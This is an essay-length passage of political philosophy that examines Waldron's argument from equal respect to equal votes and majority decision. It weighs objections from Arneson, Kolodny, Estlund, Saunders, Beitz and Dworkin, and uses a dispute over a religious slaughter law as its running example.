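In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) imagines five strangers in danger high on a mountain so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers who have led others to safety, and two know nothing about climbing. The two propose that all five have an equal vote on the route, since the choice affects them all equally. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, get their way. Arneson sides with the mountaineers. He thinks nobody has a right to share in decisions if their participation would make those decisions worse and cause others serious, avoidable harm.

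He then changes the case to answer possible objections. If the stakes seem too high for us to notice a weak right, he makes the slope gentler, so that a mistake means only broken bones or an extra night in the cold. If autocracy seems tolerable only in an emergency, he makes the mountain so tall that the five will spend the rest of their lives descending it. He also supposes that the two beginners may leave the rope and go their own way, which shows that the three are not ruling them for their own good. He finds no right to an equal vote in any of these versions.

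Arneson calls this an illustration, not an argument. It depends on all five strangers wanting to reach the bottom, and on the mountaineers having records that the beginners could recognise as good. In the slaughter dispute, the citizens disagree about what their goal should be and so, as Waldron said about courts, about whose record is good. Arneson could accept all this and still deny that an equal say is a basic right, because the difficulty of identifying competent rulers is a practical reason for democracy. He does not recommend dictatorship, and he notes that someone who judges regimes entirely by their results may well conclude that democracy is the best choice in many modern societies.

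His claim about power is harder to answer, because it has some appeal even for Waldron's supporters. Few people think, for example, that a parent's authority over a child exists for the parent's sake. But the claim also rules out a basic right of the wise to rule. If nobody has a natural title to power over others, a defender of equal votes may say that equal shares should be the starting point, as they would be for a cake that nobody baked. According to the handout, Arneson answers that people differ in relevant ways, such as how hard they try to work out what justice requires and how well they do it. Insisting on equal shares despite those differences assumes equal standing, which the cake analogy does not establish.

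### What the insult could be

Perhaps unequal votes are wrong because of what they convey to people who have fewer. Waldron's argument needs an account of how this could be so, and the obvious accounts fail. Howard's *The labors of justice* discusses three that the philosopher Niko Kolodny had rejected.

On one account, excluding people conveys that their interests don't matter. Yet defenders of exclusion, including traditional defenders of colonial rule, have often claimed to serve the interests of those they excluded. They were usually wrong, but a person could sincerely make that claim. On a second account, exclusion conveys that the people excluded will probably vote for unjust laws. This may be a justified prediction, and telling people so is not obviously objectionable. On the third account, exclusion conveys that they do not understand their own good. But someone can doubt the butcher's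 judgement about justice without saying that he manages his own life badly. According to Howard, Waldron relies on the first two accounts.

Howard finds a better idea in a remark that Waldron made but did not develop. People owe one another duties of respect and mutual aid, and they fulfil many of these duties through the state. Waldron wrote that because the state organises how each person's duties are carried out alongside everyone else's, each person has a right to a say in how it does so.

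Howard builds an argument on this. Every moral agent has a duty to help create and maintain just institutions. This work consists largely of making and enforcing law, because moral principles alone are too indefinite to guide people, and because people need some assurance that others will do their part. The duty is the same for all, whatever their race, religion, sex or talents. Shutting someone out of lawmaking therefore amounts to telling him, falsely, that this work is none of his business. The butcher has a claim to a vote on the slaughter law partly because it affects him, and partly because he shares responsibility for seeing that it is fair to his own community and to everyone else.

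This version avoids several of the earlier difficulties. It starts from people who have duties, so the baby, who has rights but no duties yet, is no longer a problem. It also does not require confidence in anybody, because, as Howard points out, a person who will probably neglect a duty still has it. Pessimism about voters is therefore no ground for excluding them. The respect Howard has in mind is *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving proper weight to a fact about someone, which is different from thinking well of them. Here the fact is that the person is capable of justice.

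It is less clear that the argument yields an *equal* say. All the sailors on a ship may have the same duty to bring the passengers home safely, even though only one of them steers. Howard accepts something like this. He treats democracy as a default from which citizens may, and should, depart when another method would serve justice better. His example is the central bank, which elected governments set up to take monetary decisions out of voters' hands. So he could not object in principle to plural voting if it served justice better.

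Howard does require that citizens be able to review such an arrangement and take the power back, since everyone makes mistakes, and he thinks the decision to depart from democracy should normally be democratic. These conditions would considerably change Mill's scheme. The butcher could agree to give the professor extra votes on ordinary laws but would have to keep an equal vote on whether she should continue to have them. The default of equal votes thus keeps some force even when citizens set it aside. But Howard's claim falls short of a right to equal votes, because he says only that respect gives people a strong reason for them, which other reasons can outweigh.

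### Not being ranked below others

Kolodny's own defence of democracy rests on the claim that it is bad in itself for people to live as the inferiors of others, and does not depend on insult. As Arneson reports, he describes three relations of inferiority. Some people may have more power than others, or more authority to give them orders, without being firmly disposed to hold back on the ground that using it would wrong them. Or their attributes may attract more consideration than other people's, of a kind that everyone should receive or no one should. These relations are less troubling if everybody is equally free to leave them. Where people can't leave, these relations are less bad to the extent that people control their terms through decisions over which they all have equal influence.

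Hardly anyone can easily leave the state. If the professor has three votes and the butcher one, she has more power than he does over laws that he must obey. That makes him her political inferior, even if she votes to serve his interests and he agrees that she is wiser. Cobbett made a similar complaint about the slave with a generous master. Mill's point about fools who take offence does not answer the objection here, which concerns the butcher's position, however he feels about it.

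This argument supplies the equality that was missing from the argument about moral capacity, but it does not require that anyone have a say. Arneson observes that people have equal influence even if none of them has any. If a random process that nobody could manipulate chose the laws, no citizen would stand above another. Kolodny thinks results are a reason to prefer democracy among the methods that satisfy social equality. But those methods also include one that Arneson mentions, which would draw a small group of citizens by lot, give them time and money to study an issue, and let them decide it by majority vote.

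The two arguments might work better together. Respect for people's moral capacities, or for their duties, is a reason to give them some part in making the laws, and the objection to ranking is a reason to make those parts equal. The first argument would rule out choosing laws at random, and the second would rule out plural voting.

Arneson tests Kolodny's ideal of social equality with two imagined societies. In one, a leader holds nearly all political power and uses it to keep everyone else on equal terms. Arneson thinks such a society could sometimes be the closest to equality that people can get. In the other, modelled on mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics, though every Catholic can vote, speak and organise freely. He thinks this society must rank very low on social equality.

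The Northern Irish case shows that equal votes are not enough for social equality, but Kolodny can accept this. The case of the leader is a stronger objection. If social equality is a good to promote, people may have to accept one great inequality to remove many smaller ones. A defender can reply that the leader's subjects would owe their equality with one another to somebody who stands above them all, which leaves much of the original evil in place. How much it leaves depends on how much political rank matters, and Arneson doubts that it matters very much. He says that he does not feel bullied when legislators pass bills he dislikes, because he has no personal contact with them. The butcher may feel differently when the inspector comes to his shop, but he may resent the law itself rather than his share in making it.

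### The premise that remains

To get from rights to an equal say, the argument needs a further premise, roughly that among adults capable of moral thought, differences in how well they think do not justify differences in their power over one another. This premise is equal standing, with a threshold for who has it. It is a claim about authority, and it goes beyond basic equality, the claim that everyone's life or happiness matters equally. Mill accepted basic equality but rejected this premise.

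Those who dispute it do so on different grounds. Mill and Brennan allow better judgement to carry more power. Arneson thinks only results can justify giving anyone power, so equal votes are right only where they work well. Howard accepts equal standing as a default but would set it aside for the sake of justice. Steinhoff disputes equal worth, an objection that bears on equal votes only if one derives them from equal worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the concept of equal worth did not exist for much of history, when the idea that some human beings were naturally inferior was ubiquitous.

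Waldron cannot dismiss all these opponents as contemptuous of their fellow citizens. Mill wanted labourers to vote, and Brennan worries about what incompetent voters do to others. By Waldron's own standard their disagreement is reasonable, since they are competent people arguing in good faith. He can still maintain that they are mistaken, and Kolodny's argument gives him a good reason to. But he would then be defending a moral view about political rank, and believing in rights does not commit a theorist to that view. Equal standing also does not settle how to turn equally weighted votes into a decision when citizens are divided.

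## From an equal say to majority decision

In the slaughter example, where sixty per cent of the citizens vote yes, majority decision would enact the law. A rule requiring two-thirds support for any law that burdens a religious practice would defeat it. The citizens could also draw one ballot at random and follow it, or ignore the ballots and flip a coin. None of these rules gives any citizen a bigger vote than another.

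Philosophers have written surprisingly little about why majority decision should be the normal choice. Waldron (1999), in *The physics of consent*, finds a line on it in Aristotle, a few lines in Hobbes and a page in Locke, and thinks none of them an adequate defence. *Law and Disagreement* defends majority decision as a way of respecting people. In a passage that Eisgruber quotes, Waldron says it does this by giving votes "equal weight or equal potential decisiveness", and so is more than a technical device for getting people to act together. *Decisiveness* is the probability that changing one person's vote would change the outcome. Waldron suspects that majority decision is the only procedure consistent with equal respect in a purely procedural sense, but doubts that anyone can prove it.

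The two-thirds rule treats the voters alike but not the options, since thirty-four citizens in a hundred could block a law that the other sixty-six want. Nebraska has a rule of this kind for its supreme court, where five of the seven judges must agree to hold a state law unconstitutional. Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, calls this "by no means a silly position". People who favour such a rule usually think one kind of mistake is worse than the other, for example that wrongly burdening a religion is worse than wrongly exempting it. Citizens who disagree about slaughter will probably also disagree about which mistake is worse. May's theorem, a formal result about choices between two options, supports majority decision if they want a rule that favours neither side and lets the votes alone fix the outcome. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance.

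### The coin flip

Estlund objects that if voting matters because it is fair, a coin flip would do just as well and take much less effort. In *Democratic Authority*, he imagines that candidates and proposals emerge in the usual way, but officials choose among them at random instead of holding a vote. Nobody would have to campaign or count ballots, and everyone would be equally unable to change the outcome. Hardly anyone would accept this as a way of making laws, and Waldron agrees that it would be inappropriate. Estlund concludes that people must value something about voting besides its fairness.

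He supports this with an account of procedural fairness. A procedure is perfectly fair if its result would be the same whatever the people involved were like. A coin toss meets this standard because its result doesn't depend on the butcher's faith, the professor's degrees, or how either would vote. Majority decision comes close, because it makes no difference who cast which ballot. But its result does depend on how people vote, which is a fact about them. Estlund thinks laws should depend on votes, but for reasons other than fairness. He points out that letting a majority vote decide the order in which people are conscripted would normally be deeply unjust.

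One could reject this definition because a judge who tossed a coin to decide a lawsuit would treat both parties the same, yet both could call it unfair that the judge had not listened to them. Estlund can answer that their real complaint is about the risk of a wrong verdict. That risk is part of their complaint, but people also want a hearing when they expect to lose.

Anyone who believes in a right to participate can object more simply that a coin flip gives nobody a say. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, agrees with Estlund that a lottery among options treats everyone fairly, but denies that it is democratic, because in a democracy decisions must respond to people's expressed wishes. On his view, Estlund's objection shows that fairness is only part of the case for democracy. Waldron could also use this defence, which appeals to responsiveness as well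 as equality, since his argument from moral capacities already counts against choosing laws at random.

A *random ballot* is harder to reject, because it is responsive too. Everyone votes, and an official draws one ballot, which settles the matter. Saunders calls this lottery voting. Estlund's earlier paper *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* uses the name "Queen for a Day" for the similar method of picking a citizen at random to decide. Estlund contrasts that method with a coin flip among all the proposals that have any support after public debate, which would give a proposal with three supporters the same chance as one with three million. He remarks that the coin flip can even look fairer, since no view is at a disadvantage for being unpopular. With a random ballot, a proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. The slaughter law would have a 60 per cent chance, and the butcher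 would have exactly as much say in it as anyone else.

### The greatest equal chance

Waldron anticipated the lottery in *The Dignity of Legislation*. In a passage that Estlund quotes, he suggests that an equal distribution should be "at the highest level consistent with equality". Two children have equal shares of a cake if each gets a crumb and their father throws the rest away, but it would be better to give them half each. Waldron argues that majority decision is similarly better than a lottery because it gives each vote a greater chance of determining the outcome. He repeated the claim fifteen years later in *Five to Four*, in a footnote about Saunders.

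Estlund calculated how decisive a vote is when every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. Suppose there are five voters. Under majority decision, the butcher's vote changes the outcome only if the other four split two against two. Four people can vote in sixteen ways, six of which are even splits, so his decisiveness is 6/16, or 0.375. With a random ballot, his vote decides the outcome only if the official draws it, which has a probability of 0.2. With a coin flip, his decisiveness is zero. On Estlund's assumption, in larger groups too, a vote is more decisive under majority decision than under a random ballot.

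The result changes if opinion leans one way. Suppose there are n voters, where n is odd, and each of the others independently votes yes with probability p. One person's vote is decisive under majority decision only if the others divide evenly, and the probability of that is

C(n−1, (n−1)/2) × (p(1−p))^((n−1)/2)

The first term is the number of ways to pick half of the other voters, and the second is the probability that exactly those people vote yes and the rest vote no. For a random ballot the figure is 1/n, whatever p is.

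| Voters | Probability that each other voter says yes | Decisiveness under majority decision | Decisiveness with a random ballot | Decisiveness with a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.6 | 0.0103 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.000013 | 0.0099 | 0 |

With 101 voters and evenly balanced opinion, each voter is about eight times as likely to be decisive under majority decision as under a random ballot. If each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that advantage almost disappears. At 70 per cent, each voter is about 760 times as likely to be decisive under the random ballot. The larger the electorate, the closer opinion has to be to an even split for majority decision to give each voter the better chance. With a million voters, the random ballot gives the better chance once each of the others is more than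 about 50.2 per cent likely to vote yes.

Waldron could reply that people choose a voting rule before they know how opinion will divide on future questions, and that 0.5 is the natural figure to use when they don't know. But setting p at 0.5 means being confident that the vote will be close. If a million people each voted by tossing a coin, the yes vote would almost certainly fall between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. Someone who had no idea how opinion would divide might treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of being decisive under majority decision, averaged over those values, is exactly 1/n, the same as with a random ballot.

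In a large electorate, then, Waldron's claim holds only if near-even divisions are more common than they would be if every level of support were equally likely. They may be, because parties compete for voters in the middle. But that depends on politics and could differ between countries and issues, and equal respect does not guarantee it.

Each voter's chance of deciding a large election is also tiny. Eisgruber observes that voters can be confident their own ballot will not matter. Even if the margin were a single vote, he thinks the Florida count of 2000 suggests that counting errors would probably exceed it. It would be odd if respecting the butcher mainly meant giving him a tiny chance of breaking a tie.

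### Why decisiveness should matter

Even where the arithmetic favours Waldron, he needs a reason to want people to be as decisive as possible. Estlund argues that fairness does not supply one. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip gives everyone an equal chance of seeing their preferred option win, and it is unclear why fairness should depend on the chance of being decisive instead. He does not think equal respect supplies a reason either, since a coin flip treats everyone with equal respect. So Waldron's answer adds to equality the value of people having as much power over common decisions as they can all have equally. This is appealing, but someone who agrees with Arneson that only good results can justify power over others would see no reason to maximise that power.

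Estlund adds that anyone who valued decisiveness would want very small legislatures. If opinion is evenly balanced, each member of an assembly of three has a 50% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 8.0% in an assembly of 101. Yet Waldron praises large assemblies whose members differ from one another.

A defender could reply that an assembly of three leaves everybody outside it with no power at all. That is a fair point but only a partial answer, because the citizens could choose the members by lot. Suppose 101 citizens draw five members, who then decide by majority. If opinion is evenly balanced, each citizen's chance of being drawn and then casting a decisive vote is about 0.019, well below the 0.080 that a vote of all 101 would give, so the defender is right in that case. But if each person has a 70 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance with five members is about 0.013,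 a thousand times higher than in the full vote, and no other odd number of members would do better. Someone who wanted to maximise equal decisiveness would therefore have to favour tiny assemblies on lopsided questions and mass votes on close ones.

Estlund thinks Waldron wants large assemblies for a different reason. Debate among many people with different experiences can make a decision wiser, and neither fairness nor decisiveness requires such debate. The London Review of Books' *The Dignity of Legislation* points out that Waldron's book defends both the superior wisdom of larger bodies and the fairness of majority decision. Estlund objects that Waldron leaves wisdom out when he explains why people should accept the result.

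### What most people think best

A simpler reply to the coin-flip objection is that voting, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. This reply does not assume that the majority is right or depend on anyone's chance of being decisive. In a landslide, no single ballot changes the outcome, but the outcome still reflects what most citizens wanted. The reply also gives a reason to prefer majority decision to a random ballot, which would reject the slaughter law 40 per cent of the time even though most voters supported it.

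In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that a defender of voting could take this position, and that its standard is minimal. But it is a standard for outcomes, which should reflect what more people prefer, and he insists that it does not follow from treating people equally. Supporters of majority decision then have to defend that standard as a value of its own.

Saunders discusses an argument by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that might help them. Rescuers can save either one person or a group of five. If they toss a coin, the additional people in the larger group can object that their presence has made no difference. Scanlon concludes that the rescuers should save the five. In the slaughter vote, the citizens who make the yes side larger than the no side could raise the same objection to a coin flip. They could not raise it against a random ballot, because each additional supporter makes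 the law more likely to pass. Scanlon's argument therefore explains why numbers should count, but it does not show that the larger number should always win.

Estlund's own explanation for preferring votes to coin flips is that people expect voters to show at least some intelligence about the question. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how majority decision could make good use of even modest intelligence. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 0.6 chance of finding it. A majority of three voters will then be right with probability 0.648, and a majority of five with probability 0.683. With about forty voters, the probability passes 0.9. A random ballot would be right with probability 0.6 however many people voted, since it uses only one person's judgement, and a coin flip would be right half the time. Majority decision therefore has a large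 advantage over both lotteries, but this argument for it relies on the value of getting things right as well as on equality.

In *Five to Four*, Waldron calls this use of Condorcet's theorem gimmicky, partly because the same arithmetic applies to drawing coloured balls from an urn. His more practical objection is that people on the losing side of a bitter dispute usually believe their opponents are more likely to be wrong than right. If they are correct about that, and the average voter's chance of being right is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Waldron was discussing supreme court judges and abortion, but the point also applies to the slaughter law. The religious minority might trust their neighbours' judgement about roads and taxes, but probably not about religious exemptions.

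### Minorities that always lose

Suppose that the same 60 per cent of citizens oppose the same 40 per cent on every question that concerns religion, including burial, public holidays and school uniforms. The 40 per cent never win under majority decision. They would win 40 per cent of the time on average with a random ballot, and half the time with a coin flip. Over ten votes by random ballot, the chance that they would lose every time is only about six in a thousand.

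Decisiveness does not capture what is wrong with the position of a permanent minority. When a large electorate always divides sixty to forty, changing one vote never alters a majority decision. Members of both groups therefore have the same decisiveness, zero, even though the larger group gets its way every time.

Saunders bases his defence of the random ballot on cases where the same people always lose. If five voters out of nine always vote together, the other four may sometimes get what they want, when the five happen to want it too, but their votes never make the difference. He says that, to a group that knows it will lose every vote, majority decision is like an offer to settle disagreements by tossing a biased coin. Waldron mentions the consolation that people who lose today may win tomorrow, which Alexis de Tocqueville thought gave every American a personal interest in obeying the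 law. That is a good reason to accept majority decision where majorities shift from one issue to another, but a permanent minority cannot expect to win later.

Saunders argues that giving every group an equal chance of winning would not be fair either. He imagines a society in which three-quarters of the people, the economizers, care only about cost, and the rest, the aesthetes, will pay for clean streets and trees. If they face four such decisions, the economizers win all four under majority decision. With coin flips the aesthetes can expect to win two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. With random ballots they can expect to win one. Saunders concludes that fairness requires chances in proportion to numbers. Proportionate chances do not ensure proportionate results, however, and the aesthetes would still lose all four decisions nearly a third of the time. His defence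 relies on proportionality as well as equality, and an economizer could dispute the value of proportionality as easily as a critic of Waldron could dispute the value of decisiveness.

Saunders also thinks a random ballot would encourage people to persuade one another. Under majority decision, a party with a safe majority gains nothing by winning over its opponents, but in a lottery every additional supporter would improve its chances. A group that could never hope for a majority would still benefit from growing from 10 to 20 per cent. Mill wanted each person to vote as if the whole decision depended on their ballot, and because any ballot could be decisive in a lottery, voters might take more care.

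The main drawback of a random ballot is that fewer people would get their way. If citizens divide sixty–forty, majority decision gives 60 per cent of them what they voted for, while a random ballot would give 52 per cent what they voted for on average. The minority would also have about a one-in-six chance of winning more than half of ten votes, a result the majority could hardly see as proportionate. Saunders considers a similar trade-off in a group of eight that divides five against three on eight successive decisions. If the five always win, people get their way forty times in all, but the other three never do. If each side wins in proportion to its numbers, people get their way only thirty-four times, but everybody gets their way at least three times. Saunders prefers the proportionate outcome.

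Saunders thinks random ballots make sense only where a persistent minority would otherwise have no influence. Where majorities change from issue to issue, he thinks majority decision is fair and likely to satisfy more people. A lottery is also easier to justify where the stakes are fairly small, people trust one another, and no option is terrible. Critics worry that it would sometimes put racist groups in power. Saunders answers that the policies of the Ku Klux Klan would be just as unjust if most voters supported them. That is true, but an extremist group needs the support of more than half the voters to win under majority decision, while in a lottery it could win with few votes if it were lucky. Someone would therefore have to keep terrible options off the ballot, and people disagree about which options are terrible. In the slaughter dispute, one side might think it terrible to prolong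 an animal's pain, and the other to close a religious community's butchers' shops.

The butcher might not welcome the lottery anyway. If only his own community, three per cent of the population, voted for an exemption, a random ballot would give the exemption a three per cent chance of passing. Over ten such votes, the community would have only about a one-in-four chance of winning at least once. A guaranteed exemption would be worth much more to him, but he would then be asking for a particular decision rather than a fairer way to decide.

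## Whether equal respect can be confined to procedure

The butcher could argue that equality requires his exemption, because the slaughter law treats his community as mattering less. If he is right, the principle that gives him a vote also limits the laws that other people may impose on him by voting.

On a *thin* reading, equal respect concerns only how people make decisions, and it requires that each person's view count the same. On a *thick* reading, it also concerns what they decide. Waldron's case for majority decision relies on the thin reading. The middle claim of the presupposition objection is that people also dispute the value behind the vote. Waldron can partly answer this claim if people dispute the thin reading less than they dispute the alternatives.

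### Beitz, Waldron and Eisgruber

In *Political Equality* (1989), published ten years before Waldron's *Law and Disagreement*, Beitz rejected the view that equal respect applies only to procedure. He wrote that arguments from equal respect to majority rule reflect "an implausibly narrow understanding of the more basic principle", because they leave out how political outcomes treat people.

As Eisgruber reports, Waldron replies that even if most people agreed with Beitz, the thick reading of respect would be "unusable in society's name in the circumstances of politics". The citizens are voting on slaughter because they disagree about what a respectful law would be. The minority thinks that respect requires an exemption, while many in the majority think that a law without exceptions treats everyone alike. A procedure designed to produce only respectful outcomes would have to adopt one of these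 views, and Waldron says it would then fail to respect people who disagree. He concludes that only the thin reading is workable, though he calls it "impoverished".

Eisgruber calls this a non sequitur, because majority rule is itself a disputed conception of equal respect and so also favours some people's views over others'. He adds that many people support a system in which majorities decide most questions and courts protect certain rights. In his view, Waldron cannot treat majority rule alone as common ground, because those protections made majority rule attractive to them.

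A review of Waldron's *The Dignity of Legislation* in the London Review of Books makes a similar objection. Every institutional design favours some disputed view of justice or respect, and we cannot decide from this alone how much a society should build into its framework and how much it should leave to politics. The reviewer imagines being a secular citizen of Turkey, grateful that the constitution guarantees a secular state. People who want religious law would find that guarantee unacceptable, but no design could satisfy both sides.

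The phrase "in society's name" suggests a principle that could support Waldron's reply. Estlund thinks Waldron often reasons, without saying so, as if no political justification could rest on grounds to which someone might reasonably object. This principle would exclude the thick reading. But it would also exclude the thin one if Mill's case for plural voting is a reasonable objection to equal votes, as it seems to be by Waldron's standard of competence and good faith. Waldron therefore needs to argue that people dispute the thin reading less than the thick one, or that the thin reading can do something the thick one can't.

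### Less disputed but not neutral

At first the comparison seems to favour Waldron. Most people who hold the thick reading think that equal respect requires an equal say and something more. Since they also accept the demand for an equal say, that demand should have at least as many supporters as the two together. Mill is an exception, because he wanted equal concern for everyone's interests without equal votes, but few citizens of modern democracies would agree with him.

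This shows only that many people think equal respect requires *at least* an equal say. To reject Beitz's limits, Waldron needs something closer to the claim that, when people choose a procedure, equal respect requires *only* an equal say. Suppose that the views of a hundred citizens divide as follows:

| What citizens think equal respect requires | Number |
|---|---|
| Something other than equal votes | 10 |
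| Equal votes only | 20 |
| Equal votes and a guarantee of free worship | 40 |
| Equal votes, free worship and religious exemptions from general laws | 30 |

Ninety of them support equal votes, but only twenty think equal votes are enough. A defender who calls majority rule common ground is counting everyone who supports equal votes, while Eisgruber, who says that almost everybody rejects it, is counting only those who think equal votes are enough.

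No complete view in the table has majority support, so Waldron could point out that his opponents disagree about what the limits should be. But seventy citizens want at least a guarantee of free worship, even though they disagree about exemptions. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that how much people dispute a principle depends on how much it demands, not on whether it is procedural or substantive. "The state may not ban a religion" is a substantive principle, and in many countries it is probably less controversial than lowering the voting age to sixteen.

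The ninety supporters may also attach conditions. A buyer who agrees to pay a price for a house if the roof is sound has not agreed to pay it if the roof leaks. Similarly, some of the forty may accept majority decisions only if those decisions cannot restrict free worship. Others may prefer an unlimited vote to having no common procedure. For them the thin reading would be a fallback, and Waldron claims more for it than that.

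Verdin's undergraduate honours thesis, *Defending the Majoritarian Case Against Judicial Review* (2012), tries to defend the stronger claim. Verdin concedes that majority rule is "thinly substantive", since it depends on the belief that everyone has some basic rights. He considers that belief uncontroversial as long as nobody specifies the rights, and thinks that, given permanent disagreement, it leads to a right to participate. He may be right that the belief is uncontroversial, but it does not by itself lead to an *equal* say, so it cannot make equal votes uncontroversial.

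Waldron could instead point out again that both sides can apply a vote-counting rule and get the same answer. This is an advantage over a vague standard such as "laws must respect everyone equally". But a precise substantive rule would have the same advantage. If the constitution said "No law may forbid slaughter without stunning", both sides could see that the new law broke it. The difficulty would be getting them to adopt the rule.

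### What Waldron concedes

In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron warns democrats against "a pure proceduralist's nonchalance" about what happens to rights under majority rule. His case for participation starts from respect for people as moral agents, and he says the same premises "will certainly yield substantive conclusions" about personal freedom. They may also support claims to social and economic well-being. So respect for the butcher's moral agency is a reason to give him a vote and also a reason to let him live by his faith, whether or not his religious freedom serves democracy.

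Waldron also describes two classes of rights with a closer connection to democracy. The first are rights that constitute the democratic process, above all the right to take part on equal terms. If the majority took away the minority's votes, the process would no longer be democratic. The second are rights that must be respected for democratic decisions to be legitimate. Waldron says nobody thinks "any old bunch of people" may impose a decision on others just because more of them favour it. If a hundred passers-by gathered outside the butcher's shop and voted sixty to forty to close it, the butcher could ignore them. For a vote of his fellow citizens to bind him, something has to distinguish them from such a crowd.

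Free speech and freedom of association are obvious conditions of legitimacy, but Waldron accepts that there may be others with little connection to procedure. He compares such conditions to ownership in a sale, since the right to sell an object presupposes that the seller owns it. A thief may be able to hand over a stolen bicycle and take the money, but he has no right to. Similarly, citizens who despise the minority may be able to hold an orderly vote on its shops without having the right to bind it. Waldron says that the conditions for binding people by a vote can be described as rights those people hold.

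This brings Waldron close to Beitz. Waldron agrees that a fair count is not enough to make a majority's decision legitimate, and that its legitimacy also depends partly on how the community treats people. They still disagree about whether a disputed view of such treatment can help a society choose its procedure.

### Dworkin's conditions of membership

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to say what the conditions of legitimacy are. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), he argued that a democracy's decisions bind a person only if he is genuinely a member of the community that makes them. According to Waldron's account, membership requires more than a vote:

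- *Concern.* The community must give the person's interests appropriate weight. He can hardly be expected to accept majority decisions if other citizens treat him or his kind with contempt or indifference.
- *Moral independence.* The community must not dictate his fundamental ethical convictions, because he could not then reconcile membership with self-respect.

Dworkin emphasised membership because he thought of democracy as something people do together. *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy* (2018) describes his complaint that supporters of simple majority rule reduce collective action to a sum of individual actions. His own model was an orchestra, whose members treat the performance as a joint effort. The butcher can regard a law he opposed as something "we" decided, rather than something other people did to him, only if he is a full member of the community.

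It is hard to say whether the slaughter law meets these conditions. The voters may have thought carefully about the burden on the minority and concluded that the animals' pain mattered more. In that case, they outvoted the butcher without necessarily showing him contempt. The law leaves him free to believe that God forbids stunning, so it does not dictate his convictions as directly as a law requiring him to renounce his faith would. But he may say that a community that makes him choose between his trade and his faith leaves him little independence. That was also the original dispute about religious freedom, and Dworkin's conditions do not settle it without a further judgement.

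Waldron doubts Dworkin's argument about moral independence but agrees that some arguments of this kind succeed. He writes that some rights are surely necessary for a majority procedure to have any legitimacy.

Kaufman and Runnels (2016), in *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review*, attribute to Dworkin, Fabre and others the view that people take part in politics on equal terms only if limits on the majority's power secure respect for individual rights. Kaufman and Runnels object that Waldron's 2006 article avoids this argument by assuming a society in which most people already take individual and minority rights seriously, which they find implausibly optimistic.

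Waldron states the assumption openly, but it means that his case for a thin procedure starts from a society that already meets much of the thick standard. The butcher's neighbours may leave his rights to a vote because they can rely on one another not to abuse the vote.

### Limits that follow from equality

Thomas Christiano shares more of Waldron's starting point than Dworkin does. Flanagan, in *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, classes Christiano and Waldron as proceduralists, who think that whether a law is democratic depends on how people made it. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argues that a society should advance everyone's interests equally and that people should be able to *see* that it does. He calls this public equality. Citizens disagree about justice, and their experiences and interests bias their judgement, so the butcher can't simply trust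 the professor's assurance that a law treats him fairly. Both can recognise an equal vote as a form of equal treatment, even when they disagree about the result.

Christiano concludes that public equality also limits what a majority may do. The majority gets its authority from public equality, so it has no authority to deny that equality openly. His main examples are laws that take away some citizens' votes or their basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. If sixty per cent of citizens outlawed the minority's religion, the minority would not need a controversial theory of justice to see that the law treated their interests as less important.

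The slaughter law probably stays within Christiano's limit. People can believe in good faith that a general rule about animals treats everyone equally, so the inequality, if there is one, isn't public in the same way. The limit would protect the butcher from persecution but not necessarily from having his shop closed. A much wider limit would protect him from both, but it would no longer rest on an inequality that all citizens could see.

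Corey Brettschneider argues in *Democratic Rights* (2007) that three values lie behind democratic procedures: political autonomy, equal concern for people's interests, and reciprocity, which requires citizens to justify the use of power to one another. These values also apply to the content of laws, because citizens both make the law and must live under it. The butcher is therefore owed a vote and, as someone subject to the law, a justification suited to an equal. That justification could include the claim that stunning spares the animal pain, even if he thinks the pain does not justify closing his shop, but it could not include the claim that his religion is false.

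If judges overruled a majority by striking down a law that violated democratic values, Brettschneider would weigh the loss to democracy in procedure against the gain in substance. Waldron's position is fairly close to this. He insists that something is lost when an unelected body imposes even the right answer about democracy, but allows that there is then "something democratic to set against that loss".

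Christiano and Brettschneider both draw their limits from the values that justify the vote, and this gives the butcher a better argument than a direct appeal to religious freedom. His opponents can reject his theology, and even his view of exemptions, more easily than they can reject the equality their own votes depend on. They can still disagree with him about what that equality forbids.

Flanagan doubts that equality of political influence can define democracy by itself. He imagines a bill on, say, the treatment of animals that a narrow majority of citizens opposes. After long discussion with their constituents, a few legislators sincerely conclude that the public interest requires the bill, and their votes pass it. Flanagan thinks they may have acted democratically. But if equality requires equal influence over the content of laws, they violated it, because they had more influence than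 their constituents. If equality requires only an equal say over the procedure for making laws, the legislators satisfied it, but so would citizens who voted to give all lawmaking power to one elected ruler. Flanagan takes this as a reason to build standards for good outcomes into the idea of democracy.

A proceduralist could reply that citizens must keep an equal say over time, for instance through regular elections. That would rule out a sole ruler for life, but not one who had to win re-election every four years. To explain what is wrong with the latter, the proceduralist would have to appeal to something other than an equal say, such as the value of debate among many representatives or the danger of abuse.

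### Disagreement about the limits

Waldron accepts that majority decisions have conditions but denies that this settles who should interpret them. Dworkin proposed giving questions about the conditions of democracy to whichever institution would answer them best. Waldron replies, as he does about the reliability of courts, that citizens who disagree about the right answers cannot use this test together. A libertarian would look for institutions likely to protect free markets, and a social democrat for institutions likely to reduce inequality. To choose between these institutions, they would first need a way to decide which results to aim at.

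Waldron therefore accepts that "everything is up for grabs which is the subject of good-faith disagreement", including the rights associated with democracy. If the community put the exemption beyond any vote, it would already have taken the minority's side, and Waldron asks how it could have done so without somehow deciding the question. He recognises that this will worry anyone with strong principles, but he thinks citizens must accept that the voter in the next booth may not share their values, a bullet that "simply has to be bitten".

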